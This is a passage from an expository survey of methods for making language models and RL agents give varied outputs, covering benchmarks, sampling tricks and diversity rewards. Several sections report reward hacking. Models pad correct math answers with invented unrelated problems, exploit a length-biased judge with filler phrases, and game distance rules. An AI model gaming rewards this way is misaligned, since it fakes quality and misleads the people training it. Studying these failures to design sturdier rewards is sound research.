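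*NoveltyBench* gives each model 1,100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle, and samples ten answers to each at a temperature of 1. It reports the number of distinct answers and a *utility* score, which is a weighted average of the answers' quality scores. Repeats score zero, and later answers have less weight. Suppose three answers have quality scores of 8, 8 and 5, and the second repeats the first. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the utility is (8 + 0 + 3.2)/2.44, or about 4.6.

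| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models tested, but it had lower utility than the largest Llama model. So even a careful count of different meanings can reward poor answers. The larger models, by contrast, scored low because they repeated themselves. Eight people from the research team, all at one institution, gave more varied answers than most of the models.

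### Asking for several answers at once

A user can also ask for variety in the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for several with probabilities gives a range closer to the distribution the base model learned. The prompt can also ask for responses with stated probabilities below a threshold, and lowering that threshold increases variety.

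In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. One experiment measured the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter model's poems through its training. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. After preference training, diversity was 10.8% with direct requests but stayed at about 30% with verbalized sampling.

Human judges saw smaller gains. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

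| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, because a model with its earlier jokes in context can avoid repeating them. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

An independent test was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many right answers and measured how many of those answers they listed. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked for a plain list and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. The position of the instructions explains part of the difference, since coverage was 87.2% when the request for probabilities was in the same part of the prompt as the plain request. For an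 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that version did slightly better than the plain list, 93.8% to 92.4%.

The strongest evidence for having models state probabilities comes from training other models on the outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method, then trained smaller models on each set. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. Problems that differed only in wording would probably not have helped this much.

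Verbalized sampling works with any chatbot and can be combined with temperature and truncation. Its basic form reduces quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, and so do longer lists.

### Combining a varied model with a reliable one

Wang, Yang and colleagues get variety from the base model. In their first test, an 8-billion-parameter base model gave 8.13 distinct answers out of 10, with an average quality score of 1.28. Its instruction-following version gave 2.58 distinct answers, with an average quality score of 7.62.

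Their method, BACo, lets the two models take turns within a single answer. In the best version, the instruction-following model writes whenever its most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes if the probability of its most likely next token is below a threshold, since several continuations are plausible. The instruction-following model writes the rest. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text and the answers are more varied.

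Wang, Yang and colleagues evaluated this with 11 measures of diversity and 2 of quality, which gives 22 pairings, so a method could not do well overall just by exploiting one measure. They report a joint improvement of 21.3% over the strongest alternatives that need no further training.

On the *NoveltyBench* prompts, random switching, used as a check, supplied 26.3% of the best trade-offs among the BACo variants by wording and 17.0% by meaning. On one measure of meaning, it supplied none. The best variant supplied about 31% by wording and about 31% by meaning. Random switching changes the words, whereas the uncertainty rule makes changes where the meaning can reasonably differ.

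Four expert judges compared BACo with the instruction-following model alone. They found BACo's answers more varied in 79.0% of comparisons on *NoveltyBench* and 63.9% of those on real chatbot requests, and rated their quality higher. But BACo needs access to both models, which rules out most commercial systems. High thresholds can also make answers stop too early.

### Rare answers that sampling cannot recover

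Suppose 50 of the 10,000 unlikely words in the first example are good. Each has the same probability as a poor word, so at any temperature the model produces 199 poor words for every rare good one. Min-p removes all 10,000, and no rule based on probability alone can separate the 50 good words from the rest.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found the same mixture in real models, with good and bad next words interleaved far down the ranking. They tried possible next words, let the model finish each answer, and had another model judge whether the result was valid. They then built an "oracle" that, for the first two steps, allowed only words judged valid, and compared it with ordinary sampling rules tuned to give the most variety while keeping at least 80% of outputs valid.

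| Rule | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Nucleus | 0.25 |
| No truncation | 0.25 |

The results varied too much to rank the ordinary rules with confidence, but they show no advantage for min-p over top-k. The oracle outperformed the ordinary rules, which suggests that those rules excluded useful alternatives.

Even a model that ranks every valid next word above every invalid one can lose variety if it strongly prefers its first choice. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved this for a simplified case in which probabilities fall by a constant factor from each word to the next in the ranking. If nearly every output must be valid, the share of valid answers that the model effectively covers at least halves with each position that offers a choice. After ten such positions, it is at most about one in a thousand.

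Language models give repetitive answers at normal sampling settings. When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models by prompting them for words as unrelated to each other as possible. Across temperatures of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average.

Drawing more samples helps only if the missing answer is not too rare. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts. A different prompt may make the answer more likely, or a base model may still give it often. If neither helps, someone has to change the model's own probabilities.

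## Training language models to give varied answers, 2023 to 2026

*Post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant using example answers, human preferences and automatic checks, tends to narrow the model's output, as the poem experiment with verbalized sampling showed. Training can also make rarely sampled answers more likely, and several research groups have added a diversity reward to post-training to counter the narrowing.

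### What post-training removes

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for ten stories on each of 100 prompts. They sorted the stories into nine genres, and the ten stories for a prompt covered about two genres on average. The average distance between the stories' embeddings was 0.125, compared with 0.297 for human-written stories on the same prompts.

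They also varied how much post-training the model kept. They subtracted the base model's weights from the instruction-following version's to isolate the changes from post-training. They then trained the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction and added back between none and all of these changes. Adding more of them made the model follow the prompt and finish its stories more reliably, but made the stories less varied. With 60% added back, the stories covered 27% of the genres instead of 21%, but only 11% of the stories were complete, compared with 73% for the ordinary instruction-following model.

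In mathematics, the loss appears when a model gets many attempts at each problem. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* tested models on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. A base model solved 11.8% on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 18.9%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 24 and the trained one solved 23. Training made the model more likely to succeed on a single attempt without increasing the number of problems it solved with many. The evidence is thin, since on the 2025 competition the trained model solved one more problem than the base model.

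The narrowing is easiest to see in short answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* is named after a test in which researchers asked models 100 times to name a shade of blue. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary post-trained model, gave 18 different shades, and 40 after the paper's diversity training.

### Why average distance misleads

Chen and colleagues call their method DQO, for Diversity Quality Optimization. It rewards a group of answers for the volume that their embeddings span.

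An embedding can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. The similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their *cosine distance* is 1 minus the similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2.

As the travel suggestions showed, average distance can be higher for repeated answers than for distinct ones. Two opposite answers, each given twice, have an average cosine distance of 1.33, because four of the six pairs are 2 apart and the other two pairs are identical. Four different answers whose vectors are at right angles to one another average only 1.

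DQO instead puts the similarities in a grid, with a row and a column for each answer, and takes the *determinant*. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 when their arrows are at right angles and 0 when the answers are identical. It equals the squared area of the parallelogram the arrows form. With more answers, it is a squared volume, which is zero if any answer repeats another.

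The objective uses the logarithm of the determinant. A single repeated answer would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, which would outweigh everything else in the objective. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to each number on the grid's diagonal. The determinant for two answers is then 4 − s², and its logarithm stays between 1.10 and 1.39.

| Four answers | Average cosine distance | Distance to the nearest other answer | Log-determinant with 1 added |
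|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two copies each of two opposite answers | 1.33 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Four answers at right angles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.77 |

The determinant ranks the four different answers first, and so does the distance to the nearest other answer, which some later methods use. But the determinant scores two opposite answers no higher than one answer repeated four times, because squaring the similarity removes its sign. This probably matters little in practice, since answers to the same prompt rarely have opposite embeddings. Chen and colleagues also tried a similarity formula without this flaw and got much the same results.

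The table gives the full results of their city-recommendation test, with 100 replies from each model.

| Training reward | Cities recommended most often | Different cities | Chance that two replies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 2 | 94% |
| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 4 | 38% |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7 | 11 | 29% |

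The determinant reward produced the most variety, but seven of its 11 cities appeared only once, so counting cities exaggerates its lead. Most of the improvement over training on quality alone came from using a diversity reward of any kind.

### How much each answer earns

DQO's objective for a group of answers is the usual weighted sum, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total = sum of quality scores + α × log-determinant − β × drift

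Here α is the diversity weight, called λ in earlier sections. DQO sets each answer's diversity reward by comparing the group's score with and without that answer. Suppose a group contains two identical answers and one at right angles to them. With 1 added to the diagonal, the determinant is 6. Without the different answer it would be 3, so that answer's reward is ln(6/3), or 0.69. Without one of the copies it would be 4, so each copy's reward is ln(6/4), or 0.41. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes DQO as giving every answer in a group the same diversity reward, which is true of the basic objective but not of this version.

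On school mathematics problems, DQO raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.32 to 0.42. Accuracy on one attempt was almost unchanged, at 76.3% compared with 76.8%, but the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, so some of the extra variety was useful. A rival method that rewards unlikely answers reached a distinct-sequence share of 0.86, but its chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts was only 80.4%.

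The amount added to the diagonal also affects how strong the diversity pressure is. Chen and colleagues varied it while training on general instructions with α = 1. The second column below shows how much more a pair of answers at right angles scores than an identical pair.

| Added to the diagonal | Advantage of a varied pair | Distinct four-word sequences | Quality of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
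| 1 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

Quality here is a score from a *reward model*, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward for variety is about six times as large at 0.1 as at 1, and quality collapses at 0.1 even though α is the same. Smaller differences in quality are hard to interpret, because the paper also gives 5.92 for what appears to be the first row's setting.

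### Correct answers followed by irrelevant text

For mathematics, developers often use an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. When Chen and colleagues combined this with their diversity reward, the model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In one example, it correctly worked out that someone had 110 coins, then began an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of 5. The extra text made the response's embedding different from those of the other responses without lowering the outcome reward, since the check had already found the right number.

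One attempted fix multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would receive less reward. The model then added text that resembled the prompt. In one response, it correctly calculated how many hours Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, then made up and solved a problem about walking his dog.

The behaviour disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the outcome check with a reward model that scored the whole response. The invented scores below show why this helps where other defences fail. The plain correct answer has a diversity of 0.2, the padded correct answer 0.8 and the wrong answer 1.0. The outcome check gives them quality scores of 1, 1 and 0, while a reward model that scores the whole response gives them 1, 0.3 and 0. The diversity weight is 1 except where stated.

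| Reward rule | Correct answer | Correct answer with irrelevant text | Unusual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check, plain sum | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Outcome check, diversity only if correct | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Outcome check, quality × diversity | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Outcome check, diversity only if correct, capped at 0.65 and weighted by 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.065 | 0 |
| Whole response judged, plain sum | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
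| Whole response judged, diversity only if quality is at least 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

The padded answer scores highest under every rule that uses the outcome check. Restricting or multiplying the reward excludes wrong answers, but a correct answer is still correct when padded. Judging the whole response with a plain sum ranks the clean answer first only while the diversity weight is below about 1.17.

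Reward models are less reliable than automatic checks at judging whether a mathematical answer is correct. Chen and colleagues therefore list the need for a reward model as a limitation, since outcome rewards are standard for training models to reason.

### Paying for diversity only when the answer is correct

DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, keeps the outcome check and gives a diversity reward only to correct answers. This reward is capped at 0.65 before weighting, and its weight starts at 0.1 and falls during training. DIVER measures diversity by how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of the other answers, by the share of its formulas that no other answer contains, or by both.

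To test the first limit, the researchers tried rewarding diversity in all answers and in wrong answers only. Both versions did much worse on the tests, and their answers became extremely long because longer answers could earn a larger diversity reward. In this case, the feasibility constraint worked better than an ad hoc length penalty, which stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. The researchers did not test the cap separately.

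DIVER's accuracy changed little across diversity weights. One possible reason is that its training method, GRPO, rescales rewards by the group's average and standard deviation, as in Tava's red-teaming experiments. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, four with a diversity of 0.6 and four with 0.4. At a diversity weight of 0.1, they earn 1.06 and 1.04, which become +1 and −1 after rescaling. A weight of 0.001 gives the same rescaled rewards. On problems the model always solves, the rescaled rewards therefore depend only on diversity, however small its weight is.

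This also means a small weight gives little protection against padding. If an answer contains ten formulas that also appear in other answers, adding ten irrelevant formulas that appear in no other answer raises its fraction of unique formulas from 0 to 0.5. The researchers report no such padding from rewarding only correct answers, but the reward does not prevent it.

The DIVER paper also offers a proof that the diversity reward cannot change which policy is best, whatever its weight. Each step earns a reward for the change in diversity it causes, a technique called *potential-based shaping*. But these changes add up to the diversity of the finished answer, so the total reward is still a weighted sum of correctness and diversity. If a correct answer has a diversity of 0 and a wrong one has a diversity of 1, the wrong one earns more at any weight above 1. The usual guarantee requires the added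 score to return to zero at the end, which would cancel the diversity reward. In practice, DIVER avoids this problem by giving the diversity reward only to correct answers.

With that restriction, DIVER was the most accurate of the methods tested. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training method | Diversity of wording | One attempt | At least one correct in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
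| GRPO with looser limits on updates | 0.81 | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| DIVER | 0.70 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Preventing a collapse in randomness | 0.55 | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Rewarding success within several attempts | 0.44 | 41.5% | 56.3% |

The method with the most varied answers had the lowest accuracy on a single attempt. In a separate experiment, the researchers generated twice as many answers as they needed and trained one model on the more varied half and another on the less varied half. The model trained on the more varied half scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. Varied attempts can therefore help a model learn, but a higher diversity score does not guarantee this.

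### Quality gates for open-ended answers

A story has no correct answer to check, so a quality gate needs a judge, which in *Forty Shades of Blue* is a reward model. The paper's method, MoDA, adds a line to the prompt that gives the model one of six numbered roles. Each role produces an answer, which earns a diversity reward for its distance from the nearest of the other five. MoDA gets a similar effect from a single network to earlier work by Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues, which used a determinant to train a population of separate policies to differ.

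The gate's threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, the judge scores five answers from the original model, and the threshold is their lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between their average and highest scores. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer that scores 3.6 would pass, even though four of the five original answers scored higher.

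The table gives detailed results for the earlier comparison with a plain weighted sum. Accuracy is the average over seven general tests, with an ordinary prompt and with a numbered role. Distance is the average cosine distance between answers to open-ended questions.

| Training reward | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, numbered role | Distance between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model given roles) | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
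| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Plain sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Plain sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Plain sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

MoDA's standard diversity weight is also 100, so the gate appears to prevent the collapse that this weight causes in a plain sum. A distance near 1 is a warning sign, because answers to the same question should have something in common. The gate's advantage over a well-tuned sum is less certain, because a weight of 1 gave respectable results and the researchers tried nothing between 1 and 10.

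Above the threshold, quality has little influence on the reward. The quality reward has an upper limit, which appears to be 0.5 in the paper's settings, so two passing answers can differ by at most 0.5 in quality reward. With a diversity weight of 100, a difference of 0.01 in the diversity score changes the reward by 1.

This may explain the results when the researchers applied MoDA to a model that reasons before answering. On the *NoveltyBench* prompts, the distance between answers rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In the version without reasoning, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47. For open-ended chat questions, the paper reports that MoDA improved both diversity and quality, but "quality" there means accuracy on the seven general tests, which does not directly measure how good the varied answers were.

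### A gate for short stories

DivLM, a method by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, uses a simpler gate. It gives a story one third of a point each for following the prompt, avoiding comments about itself, and being complete. Incoherent or very short stories score −1. A story that scores at least two thirds can earn up to one more point for differing from nine others in genre, style, tone and names.

DivLM's reward for names depends on the share of a story's names that also appear in the other stories, and the model was expected to exploit it by adding names. Suppose a story has five names and one of them appears in all the other stories. Its share of repeated names is 1/5, and the reward is (1 − 0.2)⁵, or 0.33. Adding 20 invented names would cut the share to 1/25 and raise the reward to 0.82. DivLM therefore limits how many names count in the denominator, based on the number the original model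 normally used. With a limit of five, the story with 25 names still earns 0.33.

A story can fail one quality test and still receive the full diversity reward. An unfinished story with a diversity of 0.9 would score 0.67 + 0.9 = 1.57, more than a finished story with a diversity of 0.5, which would score 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. In practice, 98.5% of DivLM's stories were complete. The table compares DivLM with DQO and DDPO. DDPO has no gate and gives more weight in training to answers whose embeddings are far from those of the other answers. People rated sets of five stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

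| Method | Embedding distance | Complete stories | Human rating of quality | Human rating of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.135 | 98.3% | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 1.7% | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 98.5% | 4.02 | 3.87 |

DDPO's stories had the greatest embedding distance, but people did not find them the most varied. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people may give less credit for differences between bad stories. DQO kept quality high but hardly increased variety over the original model, which had an embedding distance of 0.125. This result is less favourable than the one Chen and colleagues reported, though it comes from researchers testing a rival method.

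Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did not train a version without the gate, so the comparison does not show how much the gate contributed. They did train a version that used embedding distance instead of their four diversity categories. Its embedding distance was 0.230, slightly greater than DivLM's, but its ten stories covered only 54% of the styles on average, compared with 80% for DivLM. The choice of measure therefore explains part of DivLM's success.

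When the researchers added back less than half of the post-training changes, the model could not stay above the gate's quality threshold, so it never trained for diversity for long. The starting models with the most varied answers had the most trouble passing, as happens with a strict minimal criterion in novelty search.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

Methods that multiply reward by diversity don't need a fixed reward threshold. *GARDO*, which trains image generators, scores each image in a group by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It then multiplies each positive score by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour. If two images both score +1 and their distances are 0.3 and 0.1, their final scores are 0.3 and 0.1. An image below the average keeps its negative score however unusual it is.

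The rule depends on the group's average, though. If four images have rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the last two count as good even if all four are poor. MoDA instead compares each answer with the original model's answers, so every answer in a group can count as poor.

*GARDO* tested the method on prompts that specify objects, their number and their positions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of requirements met from 0.63 to 0.95, but cut image diversity from 21.8 to 15.6. GARDO also reached 0.95, with a diversity of 24.95. The method without the multiplication had a diversity of 19.98. Adding the multiplication also raised a separate measure of human preference from 8.61 to 9.27, though the original model scored 9.70. The main experiments do not compare multiplying by the diversity reward with adding it, so they are stronger evidence for using the reward than for multiplying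 by it.

DARLING, a language-model training method that Tianjian Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, also multiplies quality by diversity. It uses a trained classifier to group answers with the same meaning, so a reworded answer should not count as a new one. The method depends on which answers the classifier groups together. If the classifier put a correct answer padded with irrelevant text in its own group, the padding would still increase the reward.

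*Forty Shades of Blue* trained DARLING on two sets of prompts. When asked to propose titles and abstracts for future scientific papers, the original model scored 0.155 for diversity and 4.25 for quality. Training on the first set raised diversity to 0.541 but lowered quality to 2.33. With DARLING's own recommended prompts, diversity was 0.192 and quality was 4.03. These tests also come from a competing group, but they suggest that multiplication does not reliably prevent a loss of quality.

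### When the judge is wrong

For open-ended answers, all these defences rely on a judge to identify bad answers. The judge in *Forty Shades of Blue* tends to favour long answers, even to questions that need only a few words. When the researchers trained GLM-4-9B, it learned to begin its answers with unnecessary phrases about being a model. Its quality score on the *NoveltyBench* prompts fell from 4.14 to 2.74 after training. Removing the phrases raised the score to 3.30, so they account for less than half of the loss.

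The gate also failed to stop GLM-4-9B from answering in the wrong language. The researchers had to raise the penalty weight for this from the normal 0.1 to 10 or 100 (the paper gives both figures). They also penalise answers longer than 512 tokens, but concede that one limit doesn't suit both simple and complex questions. Like the gibberish penalty in automated red teaming, these penalties cover only faults that somebody has already noticed.

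An evaluation can also fail to reveal a judge's mistakes. For general instructions, Chen and colleagues measure quality with a reward model, the same kind of judge they use in training. If the model learned to exploit that judge, its quality score could rise while its answers got worse. In their small human study, people judged only diversity, giving DQO an average preference of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 18 prompts. The ratings of DivLM's stories are stronger evidence because people scored quality as well.

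*GARDO* tries to detect the judge's mistakes during training. It optimises one reward and scores each image with two other reward models for comparison. If an image ranks above 95% of its batch on the main reward but above an average of only 40% on the other two, the gap of 55 percentage points suggests that the main reward is wrong. GARDO penalises moving away from a reference model only for the images with the largest gaps, about 10% of the total. On a task that rewarded legible text in images, it scored 0.91 without its diversity term. Ordinary training scored 0.93 but produced blurred backgrounds and other visual faults.

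This check works only if the reward models make different errors. If all three overrated the same kind of image, the check would find no gap, and the diversity reward would favour the most unusual of those images.

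## How much variety to ask for, and when, 2010 to 2026

Designers often fix a diversity weight or quality threshold for all of training, although the best setting can change. An unusual failure may lead to a useful solution early in a search, but later it is more likely to waste trials. The best setting also depends on the system and the goal. Rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, and a question with one right answer needs no variety.

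### A threshold that rises with the population

In 2012, Jorge Gomes and colleagues proposed *progressive minimal criteria novelty search*, a variant of novelty search whose threshold starts low enough for every candidate to pass and rises as the population improves. They tested it on groups of simulated robots in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*.

In each generation, the algorithm computes the population's median fitness. If the median is above the current threshold, the threshold moves a quarter of the way towards it. Candidates at or above the threshold receive their novelty as their score, and the rest score zero. Suppose the threshold starts at 0 and the median stays at 0.4. The threshold rises to 0.1, then 0.175, then 0.231, and keeps approaching 0.4. It never falls, so if the median later drops to 0.2, more than half of the population scores zero.

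The robots in the main test had to share one charging station. In 10 of 30 runs, evolution that rewarded only fitness never did much better than the random robots it started with. In some of those runs, one robot occupied the station while the others ran out of energy. In others, all the robots stayed almost still, which saved energy but kept them from finding the station.

Novelty search did well when the behaviour descriptor recorded only the number of survivors and their average energy. When the researchers added movement and distance from the station, the search mostly explored those two features, because moving in a new way is easier than keeping robots alive. In almost all the behaviours it explored, at most one robot survived. With this larger descriptor, the rising threshold produced significantly fitter robots. The search still found the same broad range of behaviours, but spent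 less time on those with few survivors.

A constant weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% fitness also solved the problem. The researchers compared both methods with plain novelty search but reported no statistical test between the two. Such a test would not have isolated the effect of the rising threshold, because one method uses a gate and the other a sum. The rising threshold still needed tuning, and the researchers tried three percentiles for it and three weights for the sum.

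A fixed quality gate can have a similar effect in language-model training, because the model trains mainly for quality until its answers begin to pass.

### Skills learned without a task

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, removed the task reward altogether. Their method, DIAYN, trains one policy to perform a fixed number of *skills*. At the start of each trial, the program draws a skill number at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the *discriminator*, sees only the state of the robot and its surroundings and tries to work out which skill is running. The policy's reward is

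log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where *z* is the skill number, *s* is the current state, q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the chance of drawing that skill. With ten skills, p(z) is 0.1. The reward is ln 10, or 2.30, when the discriminator is certain and correct, 1.61 when it gives the correct skill a probability of 0.5, and zero when it can only guess.

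The reward stops growing once the discriminator recognises every skill, so two skills could earn it in full with only a slight difference in posture. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that skills can be distinguishable without being meaningfully different, so they add a bonus for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them, and the discriminator may misidentify it, so the bonus pushes skills further apart.

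Some of the resulting skills looked useful. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, and a one-legged hopper learned to balance and hop. But the cheetah also learned to fall over, the hopper learned to dive, and the paper lists "face flops" among the skills. Falling over earned as much reward as running if the discriminator recognised it equally well. An ant-like robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but not to walk in a straight line.

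Whether a face flop is degenerate depends on what the designer wants the skills for. Someone looking for a starting point for further training can pick the most useful skill and ignore the rest. When the researchers did this and then trained the chosen skill on a task, the cheetah, hopper and ant all learned faster than from a random start. The researchers did not count the time spent learning the skills in this comparison.

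A designer who knows more about the task can restrict the information given to the discriminator. In one test, the ant had to visit five points in order. The discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass, so different ways of holding its legs no longer counted as different skills. This favoured skills that moved the ant to different places, which improved its performance.

### Different policies that are all good

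A designer with one task in mind, such as running, wants several policies that all do it well. SMERL, the method in *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), therefore rewards a policy for being different only when its *return*, the total reward over a trial, is close to the best achievable. The aim is robustness. If a change in the environment makes one policy fail, a robot can try the others and keep one that still works. SMERL was more robust than earlier diversity methods in several test conditions, but the paper leaves open how many policies a designer should train.

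DOMiNO, introduced in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), states the requirement as a constraint. One policy trains on the task reward alone. Each of the others tries to be different, subject to

vᵢ ≥ α × v₁

Here vᵢ is the average task reward of policy *i*, v₁ is that of the first policy, and α is a number between 0 and 1 called the *optimality ratio*. If the first policy averages 100 and α is 0.9, the others must average at least 90.

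In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), each policy has its own diversity weight, which shifts towards the task reward when the policy's performance is below a threshold and towards diversity when it is above. The weight therefore depends on the policy's performance instead of the number of training steps.

In simulated movement tasks, DOMiNO produced sets of policies that behaved differently from one another, including a set of ten at a ratio of 0.9. When a simulated walker had to stand, each ratio gave roughly the same task reward however many policies the set contained, which suggests that the constraint worked. Lowering the ratio allowed more diversity. The designer can therefore decide in advance how much reward to give up for diversity, which is hard to do with λ.

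The ratio makes sense only if rewards are positive. If the first policy averages −100, then 0.9 times that is −90, and every other policy would have to beat the one trained purely on the task. Adding a constant to the rewards also changes how strict the threshold is. With 1,000 added to every policy's average, the first policy in the earlier example scores 1,100 instead of 100 and the threshold is 990, so a policy that originally averaged −10 would pass. Because the constraint applies to an average, a policy could satisfy it by doing the task perfectly in nine trials out of ten and something useless in the tenth.

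In 2020, Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues kept the usual weighted sum but used a *bandit algorithm* to choose the diversity weight during training. A bandit algorithm tries several options and increasingly picks those that have given better results. The designer doesn't have to define "near-optimal", but the algorithm relies only on past results, so it could drop a high weight before the extra exploration leads to better ones.

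### A distance rule for game testers

An optimality ratio is hard to interpret for people outside reinforcement learning. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that testers at the games company Electronic Arts could adjust themselves. The testers look for *exploits* in the ice hockey game NHL 26, such as a shot that beats the computer-controlled goalie too reliably. Ordinary reinforcement learning found only two exploits in 20 separate runs, a snapshot from the left in 9 runs and a backhand from the right in 11.

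The new method, RAID, trains agents one at a time. When each agent finishes, the program records its average shooting position and most common type of shot over 100 goals. Later agents earn nothing for scoring with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position. A tester who wants more variety can increase the distance to 4 metres.

RAID reverses the roles of quality and difference in minimal criteria novelty search. Difference is the pass-or-fail test and the agent maximises quality, so an unusual shot that never goes in earns nothing for being unusual. The test stays the same while each agent trains, then restricts more of the ice for the next one.

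RAID found both of the usual strategies and eight others in ten rounds, which took 14 hours. When the researchers first showed the results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. A longer run of 30 rounds took 48 hours. The first ten agents all scored on more than 10% of their attempts, but 11 of the next 20 did not, and RAID discarded their strategies. Good ways to score were apparently running out, which a tester could use as a signal to stop.

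An agent can partly escape the rule by shooting from two places. If it takes half its shots from each of two spots 5 metres apart, its average position is halfway between them, 2.5 metres from each, so the next agent could copy it exactly and still earn the full reward. Something close to this happened in one round, where about a third of an agent's shots were more than 2 metres from its average position. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters instead of averaging them. Agents also learned to score without shooting, and at first the program did not record those strategies.

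People still have to decide which strategies are exploits and which are fair ways to score. They also have to check any repair by hand, because two runs of RAID found partly different strategies, and an exploit missing from the second run may simply not have been found.

### Changing the weight with every pick

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, use a schedule to choose which of a language model's attempts at a mathematics problem to continue. The model writes 32 short openings and a program keeps six, one at a time. It scores each remaining opening by

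ω × quality + (1 − ω) × distance

Quality is the model's probability for the opening, rescaled so that the least likely opening in the group scores 0 and the most likely scores 1. Distance is how far the opening is from the nearest one already chosen. The quality weight, ω, falls by the same amount at each pick, so the program starts with a safe choice and then looks for alternatives.

Suppose the program makes five picks, with ω falling from 0.9 to 0.1. At every pick, it can choose between a good candidate with quality 0.9 and distance 0.3, and a poor one with quality 0.2 and distance 1.0. The first pick uses quality alone, because there are no earlier picks to measure distance from.

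| Pick | ω | Sound candidate | Poor candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
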